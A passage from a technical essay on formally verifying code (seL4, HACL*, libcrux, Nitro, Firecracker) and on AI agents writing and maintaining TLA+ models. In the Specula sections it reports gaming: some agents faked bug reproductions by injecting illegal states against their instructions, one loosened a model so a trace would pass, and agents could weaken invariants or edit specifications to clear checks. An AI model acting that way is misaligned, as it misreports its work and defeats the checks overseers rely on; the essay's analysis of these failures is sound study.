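Generated tests and trace validation can both miss a code path that the model omits. Wang and colleagues modelled ZooKeeper's protocol for keeping servers in agreement, so Mocket could not find bugs in ZooKeeper's authentication module, however many of the model's steps it covered. No test generated from the gateway model would use the maintenance route, because no step in the model corresponds to it. Trace validation would catch the route only if its commands appeared in the log, and programmers usually add logging where the model has a step.

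Code coverage can help here, because a maintenance route that no test has run shows up as unexecuted lines. An engineer can also put the logging statement at the single point where the gateway asks the operating system to start a process. Every command that passes through that point then appears in the log, including those from routes nobody thought to model.

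## Proving properties of the code itself

Traces and tests compare the model with some of the code's runs. A proof about the code covers all of them, including any that go through a maintenance route nobody thought to log. Engineers produce such proofs in four main ways, which leave different things in the trusted base:

| Method | Examples | What remains trusted | After a programmer edits the code |
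|---|---|---|---|
| Prove that the code refines a specification | seL4 | Hardware, start-up code, handwritten assembly, and the compiler unless a further proof covers the binary | Someone repairs every part of the proof that relied on the old code |
| Generate the code from a verified source | Verdi, HACL*, PGo | The code generator and the handwritten code around its output | Programmers change the source, repair its proof and regenerate |
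| Annotate the production source | IronFleet, Verus, Kani, CBMC | The verifier, its solver, the compiler and the assumed behaviour of unverified libraries | The verifier checks the new code and rejects it if the proof fails |
| Translate the source for a prover | s2n, hax | The translator, the prover and its model of the programming language | The translator produces a new model, and the prover reruns the old proof on it |

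### Refinement down to the binary: seL4

The seL4 developers described their kernel at three levels: an abstract specification of what each system call does, a more detailed executable specification, and the C code. They used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to prove that each lower level refines the one above it. An invariant of the abstract specification therefore holds for the C code. The later information-flow proof relied on the same refinement proofs.

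The C proof assumes that the compiler preserves the code's meaning. A later project removed most of this assumption by checking the compiler's output. A tool translated each function in the binary into logic, and automatic solvers showed that the function did the same as its C counterpart. Any remaining compiler bugs matter only if they affect this kernel.

In 2009 the developers estimated that the original proof took about 20 person-years, with 11 specific to the kernel and the rest spent on tools and methods. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, for a kernel with 8,700 lines of C.

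The effort needed to repair a proof after a code change depends less on the size of the change than on how many invariants it breaks. After finishing the first refinement proof, the developers added reply capabilities, single-use tokens that let a program answer a message. This changed less than 5% of the code, but the kernel now created and deleted tokens during message passing, which broke invariants that many other functions relied on. Repairing the proof took about one person-year, or 17% of the original effort.

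Moving to another processor also requires more proofs. *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64* reports that the company Proofcraft finished the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm only after separate proofs of functional correctness and integrity on that architecture.

### Generating the code: Verdi, PGo and HACL*

Engineers using Verdi, a framework for distributed systems, write a server's message handlers in the language of the proof assistant Coq and prove properties of them there. Coq then converts the handlers into OCaml, an ordinary programming language. A handwritten OCaml layer, called a shim, connects them to the network and the disk.

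Verdi's developers used it to verify an implementation of Raft, and the proof required 90 invariants. They described proof maintenance as their main difficulty, because proving one invariant often meant strengthening others and updating the proofs that used them. Generating code from the model removes drift between the two, but engineers still have to keep the proof up to date with both.

PGo gives a weaker guarantee, because TLC checks the TLA+ model it generates only within bounds.

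HACL* is a cryptographic library used in Firefox and Linux. Its developers wrote and verified it in F*, a language for programs with proofs, and a compiler turned it into C. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) reports 245,000 lines of verified F*, 135,000 lines of generated C and assembly, and 1,800 lines of unverified C stubs that the compiler adds. The developers found mistakes in the specifications twice in the library's nine years of use. More commonly, users found bugs in the stubs, for example in code that handles byte order on different processors.

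A team that generates code must not repair it by hand. If a programmer patches the generated C in an emergency, the proof no longer applies to the program in use, and the next run of the compiler will overwrite the patch.

### Annotating the source: IronFleet, Verus, Kani and CBMC

A programmer can also state properties next to the code they concern. In the gateway, the function that runs a command might carry this contract, written here in simplified notation:

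```
fn run(c: Command)
  requires approved.contains(c)
  ensures  ran == old(ran).insert(c)
```

The verifier assumes the first condition inside `run` and checks it at every call to `run`. The rerun button calls `run` without looking up the approval, so the verifier cannot prove the condition there and rejects that change, which TLC missed.

The contract protects only calls that the verifier checks. A plug-in written in another language could start a process without calling `run`. `run` also hands the command to the operating system, and the proof relies on unverified assumptions about what happens next.

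IronFleet, a Microsoft research project from 2015, applied this method to a replicated service based on Paxos and a distributed key-value store. The researchers wrote the programs and their proofs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. They proved that each implementation refines a model of its protocol and that the model refines an abstract specification, and they proved liveness as well as safety. The two systems and their proofs took about 3.7 person-years and contained roughly 39,000 lines of proof for 5,100 lines of implementation. Verus supports similar contracts and proofs for Rust programs.

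CBMC, for C, and Kani, which applies the same technique to Rust, require much less proof. An engineer writes a harness, a short function that calls the production code with arbitrary inputs and states what should hold afterwards. The tool turns both into a formula and uses a solver to search for an input that violates the statement. It can report when a loop might run longer than its bound allows, but it can't detect that the harness is too narrow. If the harness passes messages of up to 16 bytes to a parser, a successful check doesn't cover a 17-byte message. Premise 2's problem of adequate bounds therefore applies to the code as well.

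### Translating the source on every change: s2n and hax

Amazon's s2n, which encrypts network connections, is an early example of running proofs in continuous integration (CI), the automated checks that run on every proposed change. Amazon and Galois have rerun proofs about parts of s2n this way since 2016. A Galois tool called SAW converts the compiled C into formulas, and a solver checks them against a short specification. The first proof covered HMAC, an algorithm for authenticating messages, at fixed input sizes.

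If a programmer makes HMAC faster without changing its results, the proof usually passes with no extra work. If a change alters the results, the proof fails and CI reports it. Reorganising the data that HMAC uses can break the proof script even when the new code is correct, and someone who understands the script then has to repair it. The engineers reported in 2018 that the proofs needed little or no interaction from s2n's developers.

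The cryptography company Cryspen uses hax, which translates a subset of Rust into F*. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) describes the translation. The tool takes a typed representation of the program from the Rust compiler, removes features such as mutable variables and references in 35 steps, and writes the result as F*. Programmers add contracts to the Rust source, and F* tries to prove that the translation satisfies them.

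The trusted base therefore includes all 35 steps and a library that describes Rust's operations in F*. The library assumes 113 of these operations without defining them, about 19% of its model of integers. The critique comes from Symbolic Software, which is not a neutral observer because it audits cryptographic software and develops its own verification tool, Verifpal. The company wrote five small programs to expose gaps in hax. They demonstrate what could go wrong, rather than bugs found in Cryspen's products.

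One gap between the model and the code involves integer overflow. Adding 200 and 100 as 8-bit numbers stops a Rust program in a debug build but wraps around to 44 in a release build. hax models addition as it behaves in the debug build, and F* must prove that no overflow occurs if the function's precondition holds. The proof holds for both builds as long as every caller meets the precondition. If an unverified caller violates it and the addition overflows, the release build returns a wrong number where the model stops.

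A second program contains a deliberate bug in the code that prepares a secret key, followed by a false `assume!` statement. The statement does nothing in Rust but becomes an axiom in F*, so F* can prove anything after it. Provers generally let engineers assume things without proof, because they need to do so during development. A reviewer can search the code for these assumptions, but a successful verification result alone doesn't show that they are there.

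The critique is less convincing about rotations, which move a number's bits around in a circle. hax's library does not define what a rotation computes, and Symbolic Software argues that F* would therefore accept a cipher that rotates by 15 bits instead of 16. That is true if the proof only has to show that the program never stops with an error. But if the specification uses the same rotation function with 16, F* cannot prove that the two results are equal, so a proof that the cipher matches its specification would fail.

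Symbolic Software's example with `while` loops has a similar weakness. If the programmer doesn't explain why a loop ends, hax generates a condition that requires 0 < 0, which is impossible and should make the proof fail. The condition becomes dangerous when someone instructs F* to accept the whole module without checking it. Symbolic Software says projects deal with such loops this way in practice. In the company's own tests, F* fully accepted three of the five programs and failed on the two with `while` loops, because of a solver limitation that the company considers unrelated.

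### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Fonseca and colleagues looked for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, a verified key-value store, for their 2017 study. They reviewed the code and the assumptions behind each proof, and then tested the systems, concentrating on the places where verified code meets unverified code. They found:

| Where the bug lay | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Interfaces between verified code and the network, disk or operating system | 11 |
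| Specifications | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 |

In Verdi's key-value store, for example, a handwritten routine encoded requests incorrectly, which let a client inject extra commands. One specification error was that IronFleet's specification did not guarantee that a request takes effect exactly once. The gateway's rule R ⊆ A has the same weakness. IronFleet also had a tool error, in which its build system reported success after the prover had crashed.

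The researchers found no errors in the protocols themselves, although such errors are common in unverified distributed systems. This is evidence that the proofs worked. However, the study covered only three research prototypes, and the researchers deliberately searched at the interfaces, so the proportions may not apply to other verified software. They also built a toolkit that tests these interfaces and can detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

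Isabelle and Coq check every proof step with a small kernel, so a mistake in their automation should not produce a false theorem. Dafny, Verus and F* usually accept the solver's answer without a separately checked proof, which saves a lot of work but adds the solver, a large program, to the trusted base.

### The libcrux dispute

libcrux is Cryspen's cryptographic library in Rust. Confidential inference depends on cryptographic code of this kind for encrypted connections and signatures. The project page of libcrux described it as "a formally verified cryptographic library", though Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief scientist, writes that not all of its code is verified yet.

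In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs. Kobeissi runs Symbolic Software, so his account needs independent support.

Published advisories document several of the faults in running code. GitLab's *libcrux incorrectly calculates on aarch64* (2025) describes an unverified fallback for some Arm processors that passed the wrong arguments to a function. This error corrupted SHA-3 hashes, which led to wrong encryption keys and invalid signatures. Bhargavan acknowledges that he introduced the bug and had tested only on machines that did not use the fallback. In a separate advisory, Cryspen (2026) credits Kobeissi with reporting a duplicated step in generating signature keys and an error that made a program crash instead of returning a failure.

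Another fault affected ML-DSA, a signature algorithm designed to resist quantum computers. Its verifier must reject a signature if any number in one part of it reaches the limit γ₁ − β. In the smallest version of ML-DSA, this is:

131,072 − 78 = 130,994

According to Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in CE Labs' libcrux* (2026), which calls Cryspen "CE Labs", the verifier used 2γ₁ − β, or 262,066, instead. The encoding cannot represent numbers above 131,072, so the check never rejected anything. RustSec's *Incorrect Check of Signer Response Norm During Verification* (2026) confirms that libcrux accepted signatures that other implementations would reject, and that version 0.0.8 fixed the error. GitLab's *libcrux* (2026) confirms a second fault in signature verification, a missing limit on the last of a series of counters.

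Symbolic Software says the build configuration admitted the modules containing both faults, so F* accepted them without checking any proof. The configuration listed 27 lower-level modules for verification, including those for arithmetic and data types, but not the top-level code that decides whether a signature is valid. Verifying the arithmetic does not show that the verifier compares the result with the right limit.

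None of these advisories covers the four errors in specifications and proofs. The evidence for these errors is the code that Symbolic Software quotes, though some of it can be checked by hand. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) reports three of the errors, all involving ML-KEM, an algorithm for agreeing on encryption keys.

The first is a wrong constant. ML-KEM decompresses a d-bit number x by multiplying it by 3,329, dividing by 2ᵈ and rounding to the nearest whole number. To round this way, a program adds half the divisor before dividing, but the specification always added 1,664:

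- Correct: ⌊(3329x + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ⌋
- libcrux's specification: ⌊(3329x + 1664) / 2ᵈ⌋

With d = 1 and x = 0, the correct answer is 0, but the specification gives 832. Symbolic Software claims that the two formulas disagree on every input for each value of d that ML-KEM uses. The arithmetic supports this for d = 1, 4, 5 and 10, but for d = 11 the formulas agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 inputs, including zero.

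libcrux's Rust code used the correct formula. A completed proof that the code matched the specification would therefore have failed and exposed the mistake, but the build admitted the module that was supposed to contain this proof. The second error, a missing conversion between two representations of a polynomial in the encryption specification, survived in a similar way while the Rust code performed the conversion correctly.

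The third error was a lemma stating that certain 12-bit numbers fit in one bit, although they can be as large as 4,095. F* would presumably have rejected the lemma if it had checked it, but the lemma was in a module classed as slow, and the build accepted slow modules without checking their proofs by default. libcrux's status page still listed the module's correctness as verified.

Symbolic Software reported the multiplication error a week later. It was in the specification of instructions that Intel-compatible processors use for ML-DSA. The specification defined the product of x and y as x times x, so 3 times 2 was 9. The running program used the processor's own instruction, which multiplied correctly.

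F* didn't detect this because the definition was hidden from its solver. The solver relied instead on several statements about the function, such as that multiplying by a power of two shifts the bits to the left. F* treated these statements as axioms because the developers had not proved them. The axioms described ordinary multiplication, so they implied that 3 times 2 is 6.

A contradiction between a definition and an axiom lets F* prove anything. Symbolic Software's conclusion that all the proofs built on these axioms are unsound probably overstates the practical damage, because a proof that uses only the axioms does not depend on the wrong definition and would still pass after the definition was corrected. Proofs that reveal the definition are at risk. The axioms themselves are also a risk, because leaving them unproved would let a false one through.

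Bhargavan replied before the report on multiplication appeared. He wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" and that all the code must be reverified before any proposed change is merged. Symbolic Software answered by citing the three ML-KEM errors and said that no CI configuration in the repository enabled proof checking of slow modules. If so, a change could pass CI without F* checking those modules' proofs. Bhargavan's claim about bugs might still be true of code whose proofs F* did check, but then the status page should not have counted the module with the false lemma as verified.

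Another advisory, RustSec's *Signature Verification on AVX2 Platforms Mishandles Edge Case* (2026), reports that code for Intel-compatible processors could accept an invalid signature under a maliciously generated key, and rates the flaw's severity 8.2 out of 10. It does not specify whether any proof covered the faulty function.

In slides presented at the OpenSSL Conference, Bhargavan credited the verification work with exposing KyberSlash, a flaw in several widely used implementations of Kyber, the algorithm from which ML-KEM developed. These implementations divided secret numbers, and the time a division took could reveal information about those numbers. Cryspen's tools forbid such operations in the Rust source, although a compiler can still introduce timing leaks later.

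Some users don't run the Rust code at all. bshastry, a blogger who compares post-quantum libraries by running them against one another, points out that the C code in the messaging app Signal comes from three further translation tools. Symbolic Software quotes a comment explaining that a programmer avoided returning early from a loop in the original signature code because this triggered a bug in one of these tools. A proof about the Rust code could stop applying to the program in use at any of these translation steps.

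Kobeissi also examined Amazon's verified cryptographic library and found the same types of failure. He says the two projects differ in how they manage these failures, specifically in how they document what the proofs cover, whether their CI runs the proofs, and how clearly they state the proofs' scope in public.

### Isolation layers: Nitro and Firecracker

The Nitro Isolation Engine is the verified part of Amazon's hypervisor. Mulligan (2025) explains in *Nitro Isolation Engine* that its engineers defined μRust, a restricted subset of Rust, and specified the subset's semantics in Isabelle/HOL. They wrote the engine in μRust and proved that its functions satisfy their contracts. Engineers used two other tools, Iris and Verus, for the locks that coordinate processor cores.

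In December 2025, Mulligan wrote that the engine "behaves as specified for all operations". Later statements are narrower. The abstract of a 2026 conference talk by Becker, Chong and colleagues gives the following coverage:

| Covered by the proofs | Still to come |
|---|---|
| The core requests for managing virtual machines | Management of PCI devices, such as network cards and accelerators |
| Power management for virtual machines, and various utility requests | The virtual interrupt controller, which delivers signals from devices |
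| Part of the handling of aborts, which occur when a memory access or instruction fails | Further functionality |

Saidi likewise limits the claim to requests for starting, running and shutting down a virtual machine. In its slides, AWS (2026) promises "no unauthorized information flow between VMs", and a customer needs the coverage list to interpret that. Becker, Chong and colleagues prove that a virtual machine's state stays hidden except for information the specification allows the engine to release, so a reader would also need to see what the specification permits.

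The proofs' scope for AI workloads also depends on the hardware. The engine runs on Amazon's Graviton5 instances, which can host agents, gateways and smaller models. Large models usually run on accelerators, and the proofs don't yet cover the code that manages PCI devices. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs, but until then most customers have to rely on AWS's descriptions.

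Amazon applies proof much more narrowly in Firecracker, its open-source program for running small virtual machines. The company E2B uses Firecracker to sandbox code run by AI agents. In 2023, AWS described 27 Kani harnesses that ran on every change to Firecracker and took about 15 minutes. They checked selected properties of the limiter that stops one virtual machine from using too much bandwidth, and of the queues through which a virtual machine exchanges data with its virtual devices. Kani found a rounding error in the limiter that let a virtual machine exceed its allowance by up to 0.01%.

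These checks do not prove that Firecracker isolates its virtual machines. Firecracker relies on the Linux kernel for access to the processor's virtualisation features, and the harnesses do not cover Linux.

### How far the gap moves

Inside the verified part, a proof about the code can replace premise 3 with a theorem. The premise must still be assumed where unverified code calls verified functions and where tools translate the source. In HACL*, this boundary includes stubs that make up about 1,800 of the 135,000 lines of C and assembly, or 1.3%. According to Bhargavan, the stubs caused more of the bugs than the specifications did, so an auditor can spend most of the time on them.

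The unverified edge can also be large, as in libcrux's ML-DSA, where the decision to accept a signature was outside the proofs. The size of the verified part is therefore a poor guide to its value. For an agent gateway, verifying 90% of the code would provide little assurance if the remaining 10% contained the function that starts processes.

Proofs about code still depend on the specification expressing the intended policy, as premise 1 requires. They also depend on the deployed configuration and on how the hardware behaves, including under faults or attack. Rerunning the proofs in CI prevents drift only if the prover checks them. A build can enforce this by listing every module and axiom accepted without proof and failing if the list grows without approval.

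Engineers can test specifications too, by running them on published examples, much as the Cedar team runs its Lean model alongside the Rust code. A single test would have caught the error in libcrux's decompression formula, because decompressing 0 with d = 1 should give 0 and the specification gave 832.

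## Models written and maintained by AI agents

Keeping a model consistent with its code takes skilled people a long time. The *Specula* team had earlier spent months writing TLA+ models for ZooKeeper and for Asterinas, an operating system written in Rust. Coding agents, language models that can read and edit files and run tools, can now produce such TLA+ models in hours. But they also fail by altering a model until its checks pass, which human modellers rarely do.

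### From source code to a reproduced bug

*Specula*, published in July 2026, describes a system in which agents do the whole job without human help:

1. They infer invariants from the code, comments, tests, reported issues and revision history, and cite evidence for each one.
2. They write a reference model, keeping the details that affect an invariant and leaving out the rest.
3. They add logging to the code at the places that correspond to the model's steps.
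4. They run the code and validate the traces. If a trace fails, they repair the model or the logging.
5. They derive smaller models for risky scenarios and search these with TLC.
6. They try to reproduce each violation in the real code and turn it into a test.

About a fifth of the invariants come from the protocol a system follows, and the others are specific to its code. The difference matters when programmers deliberately depart from the protocol. Raft normally treats an entry as committed only once a majority of servers have it on disk, but MongoDB's users can choose to count copies in memory, which is faster but less durable. The agents found this choice in MongoDB's revision history and wrote a weaker invariant to match.

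The invariants also determine how much detail goes into the reference model. For Papaya, a hash map that many threads can use at once, one invariant was that no entry is ever lost. The agents therefore modelled the table's individual slots, which a model of a larger system would usually omit. They left out the hash function because no invariant depended on it.

A scenario model leaves out behavior that isn't involved in a particular danger. To look for stale reads in one Raft library, the agents switched off crashes and replaced the election procedure with a single step that picks a valid leader. Every violation in the smaller model should also be possible in the reference model. But the reference model may allow violations that the smaller one doesn't, so a pass covers only the chosen scenario.

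To reproduce a violation, an agent first uses the program's ordinary interface. If that fails, it adds delays between calls, then sets up a starting condition such as the state a crash would leave, and finally adds delays inside the code. Its instructions forbid inserting an illegal state, calling private functions or changing the program's logic. About half the violations that reached this stage were real bugs. Nearly all the others came from mistakes in the model or its invariants, which the agents then corrected.

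### Bugs, costs and comparisons

The agents found 249 bugs in 48 open-source systems, of which 207 were new. The researchers had reported 89 to the developers, who had confirmed 68 and fixed 24. The evidence for the other 160 comes from the agent system itself.

*Specula* claims no false positives, and its detailed evidence comes from the 14 systems checked with the latest version. The agents reproduced all 136 bugs they reported in those systems, although two had no visible consequence. Reproduction shows that the behaviour happens, but whether it is a bug depends on an invariant that an agent inferred, so confirmation by developers is still better evidence.

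In one run, the agents examined a proposed change to libgomp, a library that coordinates threads in programs compiled with GCC. The change added a faster barrier, a point where threads wait for one another. The agents found that the new barrier could lose a cancellation signal, so that some threads stopped while others continued. They also found a deadlock that had been in an existing barrier for at least five years. A developer confirmed both bugs. The run took about six hours of computing and an hour and a half of human review.

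Runs took 1.43 to 9.86 hours per system (median 3.69) and cost $19 to $168 (median $57). CCF's programmers were merging about 16 changes a week, so a complete run for each change would cost about $900 a week at the median price. That is affordable for a security-critical component, but few programmers would want to wait hours for each merge.

The researchers also compared the system with simpler agents and weaker language models on five of the projects. The scores in the table come from a benchmark that *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) introduced. It tests a formal model against recorded runs of the code and against invariants supplied in advance.

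| Set-up | Language model | Bugs found | Conformance score | Invariant score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Claude Opus 4.8 | 62 | 100% | 100% |
| Agent with standard TLA+ tools | Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 | 75% | 82% |
| Agent alone | Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 70% | 84% |
| Full system | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| Full system | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 51% | 17% |

Access to TLC made little difference by itself. The full system also compares the model with the code, generates scenarios and checks more invariants. Neither simpler agent lacks just one of these, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered most. The full system cost between 5 and 37 times as much as the agent alone, and some of its advantage may come from the extra computing.

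With Sonnet 4.6, the system spent 61% as much as with a more expensive language model but found only a sixth as many bugs, so each bug cost about $59 instead of $16. The Sonnet agents also faked some reproductions. Of 39 false bugs that reached the reproduction stage, they correctly gave up on 33, but for the other six they injected illegal states into the running program until the "bug" appeared. Opus 4.8 did not do this under the same instructions. Still, a test environment that blocked such shortcuts would be safer than an instruction an agent can ignore.

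### Overfitted repairs

When a trace fails validation, an agent can make the trace pass by correcting the model or by loosening the model until it permits almost any behavior. *Specula* calls the second repair overfitted and gives an example from the Raft code in the Kudu database.

When a Raft follower receives a log entry from its leader that conflicts with one it already has, it deletes its own entry and everything after it. If the entries agree, it deletes nothing. While repairing a model of this code to match a trace, an AI agent got the trace to pass by making the follower always replace the rest of its log with whatever had just arrived.

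Suppose, to take an invented log, that a follower holds entries a, b and c, all committed. A delayed message now arrives that the leader sent before c existed, and it contains only b, for the second position:

| Rule in the model | Follower's log afterwards |
|---|---|
| Delete only if entries conflict | a, b, c |
| Always replace the rest | a, b |

Under the overfitted rule, the follower has lost a committed entry. If only the leader and this follower had copies of c, and the leader then crashes, the remaining servers can elect a new leader and commit a different entry in the third position. The old leader has c there, so two servers have committed different entries at the same position, which Raft's main safety invariant forbids. TLC found a violation when it checked the repaired model. The correct repair deletes entries only when they conflict.

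Validation alone could not have exposed the mistake, since the repair made the model looser. Let L be the recorded behaviours of the code, M the behaviours the model permits, and S the behaviours that satisfy the invariants. Trace validation and model checking together require:

L ⊆ M ⊆ S

Loosening the model lets it permit more behaviors, which makes it easier to accept every trace but harder to satisfy the invariants. Tightening it does the opposite. An agent that tries to pass only one of these checks can do so with a useless model. A model that permits everything accepts every trace, and a model that never leaves its initial state violates no invariant that holds there. Passing both checks requires a model between these extremes.

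The limits still leave room for error, because L is only a small part of what the code can do. If the gateway's maintenance route never runs during the tests, a model without that route satisfies both conditions. The agents may notice the route when they read the code, but if they overlook it, neither check will detect the omission.

### When agents also write the invariants

Now suppose that a test does use the maintenance route. The recorded run contains an unapproved command, so it lies outside S, and no model can satisfy both conditions. Something other than the model has to change. *Specula* has the agent decide whether the model is wrong, the code has a bug or the invariant is wrong, and the other checks catch some wrong decisions:

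| Wrong decision | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| The agent tightens the model to exclude a real behaviour | The trace fails validation |
| The agent reports a bug that the code cannot produce | Reproduction fails |
| The agent weakens an invariant that the code really violates | Nothing in the later checks |

An invariant that is too strong keeps the process from settling, as the researchers expect of a mistaken invariant, because TLC keeps finding counterexamples to it. But the process settles at once when the invariant is too weak, because TLC finds no counterexamples.

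For the gateway, an agent could replace R ⊆ A with "every command that ran was approved or came through the maintenance route". The route's code, the commit that added it and perhaps a test would be good evidence for this change. Agents must cite such evidence before they revise an invariant, but evidence from a repository shows what programmers did and, at best, what they meant to do. It can't show that the gateway's owner would accept the result. OpenClaw's Telegram code matched senders by username, which was a security flaw, and a passing test covered that behavior. An agent reading the test would probably have written an invariant that allowed username matching.

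The agents revised invariants for 36 of the 48 systems, and often they were right to, as with MongoDB's weaker durability. For the network operating system SONiC, an agent began with the rule that the two gateways of a link are never both on standby. TLC found four legitimate exceptions, such as during a handover from one gateway to the other, and the agent revised the rule each time. If the four had been genuine bugs and the agent had still revised the rule each time, the revision history would have looked similar.

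The quality of an agent-written model matters much less for bug reports than for passing checks. Once a developer has run a test that makes the program deadlock, the bug is confirmed regardless of the model. The value of a passing check depends on whether the model, the invariants and the scenarios are all adequate, and agents chose all three. *Specula* states that it offers no formal guarantee of any of them. Its results are therefore much better evidence that a system has bugs than that it is secure.

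A model derived from code copies the code's mistakes, and it must, because the model checker TLC can find a mistake only if the model contains it. Copying a mistake becomes harmful when the invariants or the test environment contain it too.

In *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?*, Dubray (2026) gives an example from his own restaurant's payment software. Claude models wrote the code, audited it, and built the TLA+ models. The audit found seven gaps in how the software handled failures, and Dubray reproduced three in real runs. The code broke simple rules such as "no charge is lost", so a model derived from the code was enough to reveal the problem.

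But the audit missed that the code misread the format of the payment company's replies, so one of the code's recovery procedures could never run against the real service. The audit used an emulator of that service that contained the same misreading, so the emulator didn't reveal the error. One request to the payment company's own test system did. Dubray calls this a correlated-oracle failure, where an oracle is whatever decides if a result is correct. Adding another agent to review the work may not help if it reads the same code and shares the same assumptions.

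### What language models can do without the loops

When asked to model Etcd, a database with its own version of Raft, Claude produced a polished specification that ran in TLC. The specification was essentially the model from the appendix of the original Raft paper and contained little that was specific to Etcd. *Can LLMs Model Real-World Systems in TLA+?*, a May 2026 SIGOPS article by the *Specula* team, gives this as the reason for building its benchmark. A model recalled from a paper can satisfy every invariant of the published protocol but omit the mechanisms programmers have added since.

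The benchmark has eleven tasks, ranging from a distributed queue of 175 lines to an election protocol of 5,360. For each task, the language model receives source code and a list of the actions to include in its specification. The benchmark then checks the specification's syntax, runs it in TLC, compares it with recorded steps of the code, and checks it against invariants that the benchmark's developers chose. The language model being tested therefore can't substitute weaker invariants for difficult ones, although a language model still translates each invariant to fit the generated specification.

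The article reports results for 11 language models, from families including Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen. Most scored close to 100% on syntax, but the leading ones averaged only about 46% on conformance and 41% on invariants. Gemini 3.1 reached 81% on invariants.

Claude Sonnet's model of ZooKeeper's leader election was both too loose and too strict. In the code, a server's new vote replaces its old one, but the model kept both, so it could reach states the code never reaches. When a server receives a message from a later election round, the code moves the server to that round and then processes the message. The model rejected such messages, although they occur in every election.

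*Specula*'s perfect scores on this benchmark deserve some caution. Its authors overlap heavily with the benchmark's, and they wrote the invariants for the five systems in the comparison. The system also repairs its models with the same kind of trace comparison that the benchmark uses for scoring. The bugs that outside developers confirmed are a more independent form of evidence.

*Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* tested a different skill, writing TLA+ from a plain-language description. It collected 205 existing specifications and used 26 as tests, giving language models the comments from each one and asking them to write the specification. The study covered 30 models. Twenty-five had open weights, including versions of DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen, and five were commercial: GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

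The study's headline figure of 8.6% semantically correct specifications is the average for the 25 open models under the most successful of four prompting methods (56 passes in 650 attempts), not the score of the best language model. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 passed 14 of the 26 tests (53.8%). Under a simpler prompt, GPT-5 wrote valid syntax every time and passed 7 (26.9%). The open models scored zero under the other three methods, but nearly all of those failures came from the test set-up, such as modules that TLC could not find.

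"Correct" in this study means that TLC accepted the specification, which a model of the wrong system can also achieve. The figure also comes from single attempts with no chance to correct errors. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison:

| Study | Starting material | Test of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* | Comments describing a design | TLC accepts the specification | 8.6% of attempts with the best prompting method |
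| SIGOPS | Source code | Agreement with recorded steps, and invariants chosen in advance | Averages of 46% and 41% |
| *Specula* | A whole repository, with repeated feedback from tools | The same benchmark scores, on five systems | 100% on both |

Agents can more easily make a model conform to the code when they derive it from the code, because they can run the program and compare its behavior with the model's. A model written from a description is harder to check, but it is independent of the code, so it can show where the code departs from the intention. For an agent gateway, a person would ideally write the approval rule from the policy and let agents derive the rest of the model from the code.

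### Specifications that go stale sooner

Agents also write the code that the formal model has to match. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This figure is self-reported and doesn't measure how much more often the code changes.

If the code does change more often, an unmaintained model goes stale sooner. Suppose each merged change has a 1% chance of breaking conformance without anyone noticing. After n changes, the chance that none has done so is:

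0.99ⁿ

If each code change independently has a 1% chance of making the model inaccurate, the probability that the model still matches the code falls below one half after 69 changes. A team that merges 16 changes a week reaches that point in a little over four weeks, and a team that merges 160 reaches it in about three days. The 1% is invented, but at any fixed rate, a team that merges ten times as many changes gets there in a tenth of the time.

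*The Spec Growth Engine* (Grabowski, 2026) adds that coding agents read specifications to decide what to write, so an outdated one leads to more code that doesn't fit the system. Some tools avoid this by not keeping specifications. According to Grabowski, Amazon's Kiro has agents write a specification before the code and deletes it once the feature ships. The next change then can't be compared with that specification.

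An agent could instead generate a new model after every change. The model would be up to date, but it would also include any new mistake in the code. When a programmer adds the gateway's rerun button, which skips the approval lookup, the new model will contain a step that runs commands without approval. TLC will report a violation only if the invariant R ⊆ A has been kept from before the change. If agents also regenerate the invariants, the new specification may describe the button as intended behaviour, and the check will pass.

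### Blocking a merge when code and specification disagree

Grabowski proposes that disagreement between code and specification should block a merge. The specifications in this scheme are text files, one for each component, and not TLA+ models. Each file states what the component promises, which other components it uses and which code belongs to it. A program that calls no language model compares these files with the code. It blocks a change if:

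- a code file belongs to no component
- one component imports another without declaring it
- an import reaches into another component's internal files
- a component uses another that has no stated promises

If a specification promises some behaviour and no test covers it, the program issues only a warning.

In a gateway, these rules could require every component that imports the function for starting processes to declare that import, which would give a reviewer a list of places where the approval rule must hold. Such a list would have been useful for OpenClaw, which made approval decisions separately in many parts of its code.

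But the rules would not stop the rerun button, because the programmer adds it to a file that already belongs to the gateway and imports nothing new. The approval check disappears without any change in structure. Grabowski's claim that the gate makes drift "a structural impossibility" is fair for drift in structure, but most of the bugs in CCF and ZooKeeper involved behaviour.

The companion paper, Grabowski's *Implementing the Spec Growth Engine* (2026), adds the requirement that a component counts as verified only if recorded tests have passed for all its acceptance criteria. Later changes invalidate those results. Grabowski tries this on a number-guessing game. With 43 tests passing and the verification check satisfied, a reviewing language model still found three problems relating to the game's stated goals. For instance, no test would have failed if the game had used the network, which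 the goals prohibited. A trial on one small game, with the same language model in every role, provides very little evidence about how the method would work on security-critical software.

A merge rule that requires the code and specification to agree also lets an agent comply by editing either one. Grabowski wants agents to update both in the same commit, with a person approving any change that breaks a guarantee to other components. The implementation is more lenient when an agent writes the files. It marks such a change as pending and withholds verified status from the affected components, but the gate can still pass. The project's owner can also let a reviewing language model accept some of these changes, subject to human review afterwards. By then, a gateway could already be using the weakened approval rule.

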